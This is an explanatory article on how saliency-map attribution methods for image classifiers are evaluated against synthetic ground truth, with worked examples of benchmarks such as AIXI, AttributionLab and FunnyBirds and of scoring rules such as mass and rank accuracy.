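# Identity-based ground truth for saliency maps: testing explanations by whether an object is present

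## Saliency maps and why their correctness is hard to check

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for its importance to a neural network's output. Researchers use saliency maps to explain why a network classified an image as it did, and usually show them as heatmaps laid over the picture. Different procedures for computing a map often give different results for the same image and network, so researchers have built benchmarks that supply a known answer. The most common kind for images uses a network trained to detect whether a particular object, shape or mark is present, and counts a map as correct if it highlights that object. This rule is the identity-based definition of ground truth, which is the reference answer against which a test scores a result.

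The networks are mostly image classifiers, which take the colour values of an image's pixels as input and return a score, often a probability, for each class they have learned. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a photograph of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. The three highest scores were 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. They computed a separate map for each of these classes. The map for electric guitar marked the fretboard, which explains the mistake because fretboards look much the same on both kinds of guitar. A saliency map is therefore specific to one network, one image and one class score, and the same photograph can have as many maps as the network has classes.

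### How attribution methods compute a map

An attribution method is a procedure that computes a saliency map from a network and an image. Gradient methods measure how much a class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. In the plainest version the map is |∂F_c(x)/∂x|, the size of the derivative of the score F_c for class c with respect to each pixel of the image x. Input × Gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, for instance a plain grey one, averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two:

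(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα

SmoothGrad deals with the speckled look of gradient maps by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the gradients.

Class activation maps use a late layer of a convolutional network, which detects patterns by sliding small filters across the image. The layer has a grid of numbers, called a feature map, for each filter. Grad-CAM, the best-known of these methods, weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its values, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the output as coarse, since the grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

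Relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using fixed rules to divide each unit's share among the units that feed into it. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) explain that these rules conserve the total, so the pixel values add up to the class score.

Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion covers one patch after another with a grey square. LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced, divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the patches left visible. The linear model's weights form the map. SHAP is similar but sets the weights by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

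Vision transformers, a newer type of network, split an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should draw on the others. Attention methods, another family of saliency methods, build a map from those strengths. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. Rankings from convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers, which matters because most of the evidence about attribution methods comes from convolutional networks.

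### Why looking at the maps does not settle a disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how far the methods differ. They used each gradient method to rank all the pixels in photographs by their importance to a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and then correlated the rankings. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were practically uncorrelated (0.001), while those from LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. Part of that difference may arise because LIME and SHAP ranked whole patches, while the gradient methods ranked single pixels.

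Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict. In a second study, which used tabular data, participants had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Comparing the maps from several methods does not help much in judging which are correct. On brain-imaging data, *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations above 0.95 between Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, but a correlation of −0.35 between Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient in one configuration. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient both scale gradients by the input, so their agreement is partly built in and is no evidence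 that either is right. A single method can also give conflicting results. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which changing the size of the grey occlusion square moved the focus of the heatmap. A second network cannot serve as a check either. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found only low to moderate average correlations between Grad-CAM maps from different network designs on the same images, but these differences may be real, because two networks can use different parts of a picture.

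Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline image and what it means for a pixel to be "absent". They argue that every method makes such assumptions and that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. This is a fair objection to ranking methods by small differences in a score. It is a weaker objection to identifying gross errors, because a map that puts most of its weight on pixels the network ignores is hard to defend under most of the definitions.

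However, gross errors in a map are hard to spot. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications, points out that when a map marks an unexpected part of an image, a viewer cannot tell whether the network used that part or the attribution method failed. A sensible-looking map can also be wrong, since the network may have relied on something the method missed.

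Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. For a husky misclassified as a wolf, the LIME map highlighted the snow. Someone expecting it to highlight the animal would think the method had failed, but it had correctly shown what the classifier was relying on. The maps were also useful, since the number of participants who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3 after they saw them. The experimenters could be confident that the classifier relied on snow because they had chosen the training photographs. Benchmarks with a known answer depend on the same kind of control.

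*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, reports the opposite failure. One of their tests used a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels, which classified digits no better than chance. Many attribution methods still gave a tidy map of a zero, very similar to the map from a properly trained network, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Only two of the methods fully passed the checks. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failures to edge detection, a technique that traces outlines in an image and needs no trained network. A map can also be right about the picture but uninformative about the class. *CASE* (2025) describes Grad-CAM and similar methods giving nearly identical maps for unrelated class labels on one image. A viewer who sees only one of the maps would not notice this.

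For these reasons, researchers distinguish fidelity (or faithfulness), which is how well an explanation reflects what the network computes, from plausibility, which is how well it matches what people expect. The map of the snow had high fidelity and low plausibility, and the tidy zero had the reverse. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard for fidelity, under which an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

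In medicine, a map that highlights a tumour looks right whether or not the classifier used the tumour. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the classifier relies on the lesion. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the classifier's score with the drop after filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

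The same idea can be applied to the map to estimate its fidelity without a reference answer. The experimenter removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how far the class score falls. But an image with holes in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall more because the image is unusual than because the missing pixels were important. The result also depends on the size of the removed pieces and on what fills the gaps. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found fidelity scores for saliency maps inconsistent enough that rankings of methods based on them can be untrustworthy.

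### Three ways to build a reference explanation

A saliency map can be compared directly with a reference explanation, but what the comparison measures depends on where the reference came from. If people mark the regions they consider important, a close match shows plausibility. If researchers generate the images and labels so that only one explanation is possible, a close match can show fidelity. *Unifying VXAI*, a review from the German research centre DFKI, makes this distinction on its companion website. It also states that both kinds of comparison assume a network with accurate predictions makes them for the intended reason. The husky classifier shows that this assumption can fail when the training images offer a shortcut.

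Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 evaluation methods for images that come with a reference explanation. ("SAIG" is their abbreviation for synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth, and "XAI" stands for explainable AI.) They distinguish three definitions of a correct explanation:

- **Identity.** Researchers train a network to determine whether a specific element is present, and expect the explanation to lie within that element.
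- **Importance set in advance**, which the review calls "a priori". Researchers decide how much, or in which direction, each element contributes to the label.
- **Intervention.** Researchers remove a part from an image and take the change in the network's output as that part's importance.

The AIXI datasets are a worked example of importance set in advance. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, generated 50,000 training images of 128 by 128 pixels. AIXI-Shape contains circles, squares and crosses of random size in random places, with no overlaps and at most two of a kind in an image. AIXI-Color contains only circles, in three intensities. A formula turns the contents of each image into its label. The simplest version is

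y = 0.55·g₁ + 0.27·g₂ + 0.18·g₃

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the counts of the three patterns, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the circle is the first pattern and the square the second, and that scaling halves the counts. An image with one circle, two squares and no cross then has the label 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 1 = 0.545. Another version passes each count through a sine function first. A third gives a yes-or-no label, which is 1 when g₁ − 0.5·g₂ is at least zero.

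The reference map combines the positions of the shapes with the weights in the formula. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues justify it by arguing that a network able to reproduce the formula must have learned the weights, and their trained networks reached an accuracy above 0.93 on the validation images. To check the reference, they compared it with maps from a modified LIME that tries every combination of hidden and visible shapes instead of a random sample. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution of importance into another. For a trained network on AIXI-Shape with the simplest formula, the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.87 when LIME used its smallest sample.

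This check is weaker than it looks from the numbers. It relies on the fidelity of one attribution method to confirm a reference meant for judging such methods. Because the modified LIME hides each shape as a whole, the check also cannot show how importance is spread within a shape, such as whether the network depends more on outlines than on interiors.

In a follow-up, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues put the AIXI shapes on textured backgrounds, from regular lines to 5,640 different textures, and compared 13 attribution methods on the resulting TXUXI datasets. They found that methods which pass the output back through the network, including gradients and relevance propagation, were more accurate than class activation maps and perturbation methods but produced noisier maps.

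Setting weights this way is still unusual. Of the 16 methods in the 2026 review's table, 12 use the identity definition, three set importance in advance and one uses intervention. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard the other two definitions as derived from identity.

The classification is approximate because the review's table and text differ in places. Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Their benchmark is identity-based in the table, but the text lists it among those with importance set in advance. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit and an uninformative block in one image, and their benchmark has the reverse discrepancy, so the total of 12 is the same either way. Ross and colleagues' benchmark of tiny colour images is identity-based in both places, but one passage lists it among benchmarks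 with random positions while the table gives its positions as predefined. This last discrepancy looks like a mistake. The other two arise because the categories overlap, since a benchmark that makes one region decisive and another irrelevant has in effect set their importance in advance, at one and zero.

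## From a presence label to the region an explanation should mark

Identity-based ground truth turns a fact about the images into a claim about the network. Researchers know where they put the element, and they infer that a correct explanation has to fall there. The inference runs as follows:

1. The label depends only on the element.
2. Nothing else in the image predicts the label.
3. The network is nearly always right on new images.
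4. The network must therefore use the element's pixels.
5. A correct saliency map therefore falls on those pixels.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) uses images of 100 by 120 pixels, each containing a random number of small, non-overlapping coloured shapes. An image is labelled positive if it contains at least one cross. The mask consists of the pixels that lie exactly on a cross, and all other pixels count as irrelevant.

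Ensuring that nothing else predicts the label takes some care. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The network had to identify which of the six shapes was in the image. Colour, size, rotation and position varied at random, all six classes used the same set of backgrounds, and the test images used backgrounds the network had not seen in training. Ordinary photographs lack these controls, so their backgrounds can reveal the class, as the snow did for the wolves. When that happens, an outline of the animal doesn't reliably show which region a correct explanation should mark.

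All the networks in that study reached about 99% accuracy on the test images, so Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that they can "reasonably assume" the networks rely on the shape. A network that ignored the shape would have only the background to use, and the background does not depend on the class. With six equally common shapes, such a network would be right one time in six. Since five guesses in six would be wrong, a network with 99% accuracy could be guessing on at most about 1.2% of the images. Accuracy on the training images would not support the same conclusion, because a network can memorise those images, including their backgrounds.

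*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explicitly requires the network to be highly accurate before attribution methods can be fairly judged against the reference, since poor training could otherwise account for a mismatch. Its network compared the areas of circles and squares, and classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly. Some mismatch remains even at that accuracy, because a trained network only approximates the rule behind the labels.

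### Some of the element's pixels, but not all of them or only them

The proof shows that the network uses at least some of the element's pixels, but it may use only a few of them, or use other pixels as well. The usual scoring is stricter than the proof justifies. In the table of the 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, 12 of the 16 benchmarks have a binary reference, in which each pixel is either important or not. A map gets a perfect result on every kind of score only if it covers the whole element and nothing else.

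Consider black images, half of which contain a green square of 4 by 4 pixels somewhere away from the edges. A green pixel has the value 1 and a black pixel the value 0. Three very simple networks slide a template across the image, take the highest response as their score, and answer "present" if it exceeds 0.5:

- Network A averages all 16 pixels of a 4 by 4 block.
- Network B averages only the 4 corner pixels of such a block.
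- Network C averages the 16 pixels and subtracts the average of the 20 pixels that surround them.

Each network gives a score of 1 when the square is there and 0 when it is not, so all three classify perfectly. In network A, each of the square's 16 pixels has a gradient of 1/16. In network B, the four corners each have a gradient of 1/4 and the square's other 12 pixels have a gradient of 0. In network C, the square's pixels each have a gradient of 1/16 and the 20 surrounding pixels each have a gradient of −1/20. Network C's gradient magnitudes therefore add up to 16 × 1/16 = 1 inside the square and 20 × 1/20 = 1 outside it, so half of the total lies outside the mask.

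| Network | Share of the gradient's magnitude inside the square | Share of the square's pixels with a non-zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 100% |

The share inside the square is the mass accuracy, one of the most common scores. It penalises the true map of network C but not that of network B. Cosine similarity, which Domeniconi and colleagues used to compare maps with their masks, penalises both. The true maps score 1.00 for network A, 0.50 for network B and about 0.75 for network C. An attribution method that painted the square evenly, whatever the network did, would score 1.00 for all three, so its false maps would beat the true ones for networks B and C.

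Training could plausibly produce either network. It rewards correct answers, so it doesn't push a network to use the middle if the corners are enough. Subtracting the surroundings helps when overall brightness varies between images, because it cancels that variation. The surrounding pixels then act as suppressors, which carry no information about the label themselves but help the network use the pixels that do.

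Network C also shows that whether a map is correct depends on what it is supposed to measure. The surrounding pixels are black (value 0), so an Input × Gradient map lies entirely inside the square. The plain gradient correctly shows that brightening the surroundings would lower the score, while Input × Gradient correctly shows that they currently add nothing to it. A mask cannot determine which of these two measurements a user should want.

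Similar problems can arise in the published benchmarks. *Fast Hierarchical Games* tested its maps on 300 images with one cross and 300 with six. One cross is enough for a positive label, so a network could classify a six-cross image correctly from any one of them, but the mask covers all six. In the *Where's Waldo?* images, an empty circle differs from a filled one mainly in its interior, where the background shows through, so a network needs some information from the interior to distinguish them. If the mask of an empty circle covers only its outline, a map that faithfully shows what the network used could score lower for including interior pixels.

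The gap can be even wider with photographs and masks drawn by people. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) studied a classifier that labels the composition of pictures, such as horizontal, vertical or patterned. The classifier assigned individual labels with about 95% accuracy. Deleting the regions that people had marked as evidence changed its output much more than deleting random regions of the same area, so it was using something in the marked regions. However, deleting the whole image could have a larger effect, and the classifier's heatmaps overlapped the marked regions without following their boundaries closely. The paper concludes that a classifier can recognise a label without localising the regions people select. This mismatch is not evidence against the heatmaps, because the classifier may well have used a different area from the one people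 chose.

### The blame problem

The three networks in the green-square example are simple enough to inspect, but trained networks usually are not, and accuracy alone does not show which pixels a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *AttributionLab* to benchmarks that train a network on designed images. A network that recognises squares perfectly may be using the whole square, its straight sides or just its corners. They connect this to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many equally accurate models use different information.

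They support the objection with a small experiment in which they trained a network on just two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. They treated both objects in each image as the intended reference. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when they showed it only the objects near the edge, but its accuracy fell to chance, 50%, when they showed it only the central objects, because it had learned to ignore the larger part of the reference.

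The experiment clearly shows a network that does not use all of the designed evidence, but it is a weaker argument against identity-based ground truth in general. With one image per class, the 100% accuracy was measured on the training data, and either object alone was enough to determine the label. The network also used some of the marked pixels, and the argument from accuracy implies only that it would use some.

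The difficulty is more obvious for objects with distinct parts. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, note that an animal classifier may give more weight to a face than to a tail, whereas an outline of the animal weights both equally. They add that a network may learn quirks of the training images, and doubt that designing the training set carefully can always prevent this.

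Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls the general difficulty the blame problem. When an explanation scores badly, nobody can tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. The paper is mainly about methods such as LIME and SHAP, which treat the model as a black box, but the reasoning applies to any attribution method. An explanation should be true to the model rather than to the process that generated the data. A reference built from the data can therefore serve as a test only if the model has learned what the data's designers intended, which is hard to prove.

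One of Akhavan Rahnama's examples uses a dataset of points in two-dimensional clusters. For one cluster, the built-in reference gave no importance to the horizontal feature, but the decision boundary of a network trained on the data separated this cluster from others along that feature. An explanation faithful to the network would have disagreed with the reference, so the attribution method would have been wrongly marked as inaccurate.

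Akhavan Rahnama argues that other evaluations, including pixel-deletion tests and human judgements, have the same problem. The exception, in this account, is a reference taken from a model simple enough to interpret directly. In a logistic regression, for example, the log-odds of a class are a sum of terms w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a feature's value and each w is its weight. Each product is that feature's exact contribution, so any mismatch with it is an error in the explanation. But a method that explains a logistic regression accurately may still fail on a deep network, and each new type of model needs its own definition of a correct explanation.

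The blame problem matters less when the mismatch is large. If the images are well designed and the network is highly accurate, the network has to use at least some of the element's pixels, so a map of the predicted class that puts almost no weight on the element is very likely unfaithful. When a map puts 60% of its weight on the element, however, the network might also be using the element's surroundings, as network C does, and a rival map with 80% on the element might be less faithful. Presence labels can therefore expose gross failures, but they can't reliably rank the methods that avoid them.

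To remove the ambiguity, researchers have built references from the classifier instead of from the images alone. They have written the classifier as an explicit rule, set a neural network's weights by hand, or measured how a trained network responds when a part disappears.

### Classifiers that follow a written rule

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, replaced the trained network with a "transparent" classifier, whose reason for each decision is available by design. The image version, seneca-img, generates images with a black background, divides them into a grid of cells, and inserts a particular pattern of coloured cells into half of the images. The classifier gives a positive answer if it finds the pattern. Because the answer depends only on the pattern, the pattern is the reference explanation.

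The Python library teex contains a working version. The example in its *Generating image data with g.t. saliency maps* uses 32 by 32 pixel images with 4 by 4 pixel cells. The pattern covers 16 by 16 pixels, or 16 cells, and about 40% of those cells are filled with a colour close to pure red, green or blue. The pattern's position varies between images. The classifier scans each image for a pattern that matches in both shape and colours.

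This design solves the blame problem because the classifier's rule can be read directly instead of inferred from accuracy. However, the classifier has very little in common with the networks people want to explain. In the teex example, it returns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so there is no slope for gradient methods to measure. It also lacks the convolutional layer that Grad-CAM needs. The test therefore works only for methods that change the input and observe the output.

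Even for those methods, an all-or-nothing output is an unusual challenge. If the pattern has six filled cells and a perturbation method hides each with probability one half, the pattern stays intact in only one sample out of 64. All the other samples give an output of 0, which provides little information about the individual cells. A method might do badly here for lack of samples and still work well on a network whose score falls gradually. The poor result would then come from the explanation and not from a badly trained model, but it may not carry over to neural networks.

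### Networks with weights set by hand

For AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues built a convolutional neural network without training it. Its task is to identify the dominant colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. The network detects a set of predetermined colours, counts the pixels of each, and converts the counts into class scores.

They assembled the colour detector from the ReLU function, a standard component of neural networks that returns its input if this is positive and 0 otherwise. A small unit first checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

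I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

The result is 1 for any whole number above i and 0 for the rest. To recognise the number 5, the network subtracts the output of the unit for "greater than 5" from that of the unit for "greater than 4". Only 5 itself leaves a remainder of 1. Three such recognisers, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, combine into a detector for one exact colour:

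C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 only if all three values match. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as ResNet-8, a small trained network that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison.

When the task is to count pixels rather than detect presence, every patch pixel matters equally, because adding or removing one changes a count by one. The design therefore justifies requiring an explanation to mark all of them, which a presence label cannot do. Pixels in the colour being explained count for the class and pixels in the other patch colours count against it, so the reference also gives each patch pixel a sign.

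Zhang and colleagues score each map with an F₁ score, which combines precision (how much of the map's weight lies on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the map covers those pixels). A method fails if its score is below 0.5. The results depended heavily on settings that users often leave at their defaults:

- **Integrated Gradients and occlusion** passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey with the value 20 in each channel. With pure black as the baseline, a common default, they failed.
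- **LIME** failed with one algorithm for dividing the image into patches and passed with two others. Its best results came from SAM, a neural network that outlines objects.
- **DeepSHAP**, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when signs did not count. It failed when it had to separate the pixels that favoured a class from those that counted against it.
- **Grad-CAM** passed on the pixels that favoured the class, against a smoothed reference that allowed for its coarse maps.

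The failures with a black baseline need careful interpretation because the design defines an absent patch as one filled with the background colour, so a method that compares the image with a black one measures something slightly different. Still, a shift from dark grey to black is hardly visible, and a user with ordinary photographs has no "true" baseline to use instead.

Zhang and colleagues used the same setup to check tests that remove or insert pixels and measure the change in the score. They gave the network extra channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, then compared each test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking from the known reference. Adding the channels lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for a test that inserts pixels step by step, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for a test that deletes them. Removing pixels is therefore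 a risky way to measure what a network uses, unless the network can handle images with something missing.

Brandt and colleagues also set a convolutional network's weights by hand, but for a task much closer to presence detection. Their network recognises patterns of 6 by 6 pixels, defined by combinations of AND, OR and NOT. It assigns a class according to which patterns are present or absent at particular places in a 3 by 3 grid. Brandt and colleagues traced influence backwards from the class score to the pixels and used the result as the reference.

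They found that SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive values backwards, identified evidence for a class more precisely than evidence against it. On pixels that raised the score, SmoothGrad had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.77, but its precision fell to 0.47 on pixels that lowered the score. Guided Backpropagation's precision fell from 0.70 to 0.44. Tests that reward a map only for covering an object would not detect this weakness.

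Even when every weight is known, the reference depends on some choices. When a pattern needs two parts together, Brandt and colleagues give each part the full influence. When either part is enough and both are present, they divide the influence between the two parts. Other choices would also be reasonable. They acknowledge that an attribution method may follow a different convention about which pixels to highlight, in which case a mismatch would not be an error.

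The larger limitation is that nobody uses hand-built networks to classify real images. A colour detector that responds only to one exact value is much more abrupt than what training usually produces. Zhang and colleagues accept that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not study transformers. They present their setup as a sanity check. A method that fails it does not work for every network, which matters if the method is advertised as general, but passing does not show that a method will work for another network.

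### Removing a part and measuring the change

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) return to trained networks and measure how much each part of a bird matters to the network. Their dataset consists of computer-generated birds with five removable parts. There are 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 kinds of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails, which makes 2,592 possible combinations. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 of these at random as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

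To find the importance of a part, they render the same scene again without it and compare the scores:

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

Here f is the network's score for the bird's species and x is the complete image. If the score is 8 for the whole bird and 5 for the same bird without its beak, the importance of the beak is 3. Removing the beak leaves no hole in the image, because the software draws whatever lies behind it.

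The network's training data also includes birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to it at test time. When a bird's remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives each of those species equal probability. This addresses the weakness of deletion tests that AttributionLab exposed, but it requires a specially trained network.

Removing the object tests the assumption that a network depends on it. In the green-square example, replacing the square with black lowers the score from 1 to 0 in networks A, B and C, which confirms that each depends on the square. Removing smaller pieces can also distinguish some of the networks. Blacking out one corner pixel lowers network A's score by 1/16 and network B's by 1/4. But the pixels around the square are already black, so blacking them out changes nothing and can't reveal that network C uses them.

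A few parts are often enough to tell a bird's species from the other 49, so Hesse and colleagues don't require an explanation to mark every part. They list every sufficient set of parts and check how much of the best-matching set the explanation marks, leaving out birds that the network misclassified. An explanation that marks only the beak and wings can therefore get a full score if these identify the species. Another score penalises explanations for highlighting parts or background objects whose removal lowers the network's score by less than 5%, which prevents an explanation from winning by marking everything. The benchmark also tests whether the network relies on the background by reporting how many background objects have an effect this small.

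Hesse and colleagues compared 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The highest overall score, 0.90, went to BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the results. Among the methods tested on all three standard networks, Integrated Gradients did best on average, but the ranking of the methods varied between networks. Most methods could find the important areas, but all were weak at showing how important each part was relative to the others.

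Part of that weakness may come from the reference. The formula removes one part at a time, which Hesse and colleagues say assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually. Real networks may not work that way. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive an importance of zero, even though the network could no longer identify the bird if both were removed.

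Simple counting suggests that this matters in FunnyBirds. A bird without its tail is ambiguous only if another of the 50 species shares its other four parts. If the species are drawn at random from the 2,592 combinations, about 14% should be ambiguous without a tail, and between 5% and 6% without a beak. A well-trained network could therefore name most of the birds with any single part missing. The measured importances would then reflect changes in the raw score that don't affect the answer, and a method might reasonably fail to reproduce their order.

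### Part removal beyond colour images

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended part removal to binary images, time series and tables. Guidotti is the author of seneca-img, and the new paper accepts that rule-based classifiers suit only methods that ignore a model's internal workings. The extension works as follows:

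- **Binary images.** The birds become white silhouettes on black. Some species differ only in colour and look the same as silhouettes, so the number of classes falls from 50 to 47. Removing a part sets its pixels to black.
- **Time series.** A program follows the outline of the silhouette and records the distance of each point from a fixed centre. The result is a sequence of up to 1,251 values. The removal happens in the image, and the program then traces the outline again.
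- **Tables.** Each row has three features with values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The intervention lowers one feature by a single step, which avoids having to decide what an absent value would be.

Each task had its own model, and the F₁ scores for classification were 0.89 for the silhouettes, 0.63 for the time series and 0.98 for the tables. The argument from presence labels would fail for the time series, because a model that is so often wrong may not have learned to use the intended evidence. Miró-Nicolau and his co-authors argue that the model's errors do not matter for part removal, because the importances come from the model's own responses and describe what it does, whether or not it is right.

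They tested nine methods, though not every method on every type of data. Their main measure was a similarity score that equals 1 when two distributions of importance are identical. On the silhouettes, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline back through the network, tied for the highest average at 0.380. LIME had the lowest at 0.293. The standard deviations for the top two were about 0.43, so a difference of less than 0.09 in the averages is weak evidence for preferring one method on a given image.

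LIME scored highest, at 0.932, on a second measure, which tests how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant locations. The plain gradient scored 0.500, no better than a random map. LIME probably did better because its patches easily separate a white bird from a black background. It found the bird but did not distribute importance correctly among the bird's parts, an error that a benchmark with one mask for the whole bird would have missed.

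No method led on all three types of data. On the time series, RISE, which hides random portions of the input and averages the effects, had the best similarity score, 0.522. On the tables, the plain gradient scored 0.980 and LIME scored 0.560. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method is best for every task.

The gradient's near-perfect result has a simpler explanation. Lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change in the output is almost the definition of a gradient:

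f(x) − f(x with feature j lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂xⱼ

The reference and the method compute nearly the same quantity, so we should expect them to agree closely. On the silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole wing or tail, the same method scored 0.378. Measuring importance on the model itself avoids the blame problem, but the size and kind of the intervention still favour some methods over others.

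## Measuring how much of a map falls on the object

A benchmark with a saliency map and a mask still needs a rule for turning the two into a number. Researchers use at least seven such rules, and the choice can reverse the order of two maps. Take an image of 10 by 10 pixels with a 2 by 2 square in the middle as the element, and two maps whose values each add up to 1:

- Map A puts 0.15 on each of the four mask pixels and spreads the other 0.40 evenly over the remaining 96 pixels.
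- Map B puts 0.40 on one mask pixel and 0.20 on each of three stray pixels outside the mask.

In the formulas below, R_k is the importance of pixel k, G is the mask, p is the number of pixels in the mask and N is the number in the image.

### The scores and what they leave out

The simplest score uses only the highest pixel of the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it as the pointing game. An image is a hit if the highest pixel lies on the object and a miss if it does not, and the score for a set of images is

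hits / (hits + misses)

Maps A and B are both hits in the pointing game. Map B's stray pixels don't affect its score, and neither does how much of the object a map covers. The pointing game therefore suits comparisons between very different kinds of map, but it cannot distinguish between two maps that both peak on the object.

Mass accuracy uses every pixel:

mass accuracy = (sum of R_k over the mask) / (sum of R_k over the whole image)

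Map A scores 0.60 and map B scores 0.40. The score does not depend on how the importance is spread within the mask, so a map with all its importance on one pixel of the square would score 1.00. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list "Focus" and "Attr%" among the names for this quantity, and *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) calls it SCH.

Rank accuracy takes the p highest pixels of the map and counts how many of them, n, lie in the mask:

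rank accuracy = n / p

Map A scores 1.00 because its four highest pixels are the four mask pixels. Map B scores 0.25. *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* (Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues, 2023) presents this quantity as a new measure called m_GT, but it is identical to rank accuracy. It uses only the order of the pixel values, not their size. Map A would still score 1.00 with only 5% of its total on the square, since each mask pixel (0.0125) would still rank above each background pixel (0.0099).

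Using ranks prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the result. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras and colleagues (2020) used both scores on a network that answers questions about rendered scenes. For the plain gradient, the standard deviation across questions was 0.35 for mass accuracy and 0.18 for rank accuracy.

Other scores need a threshold, which turns the map into a set S of selected pixels:

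- intersection over union (IoU) = (pixels in both S and G) / (pixels in S or G)
- precision = (pixels in both S and G) / (pixels in S)
- recall = (pixels in both S and G) / (pixels in G)

*Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) applies precision, recall, IoU and the F₁ score to thresholded maps of faces. With a threshold at 40% of each map's maximum, map A selects exactly the square and scores 1.00 on all four measures. Map B selects four pixels, one of them in the mask, so its precision and recall are both 0.25 and its IoU is 1/7 (0.14).

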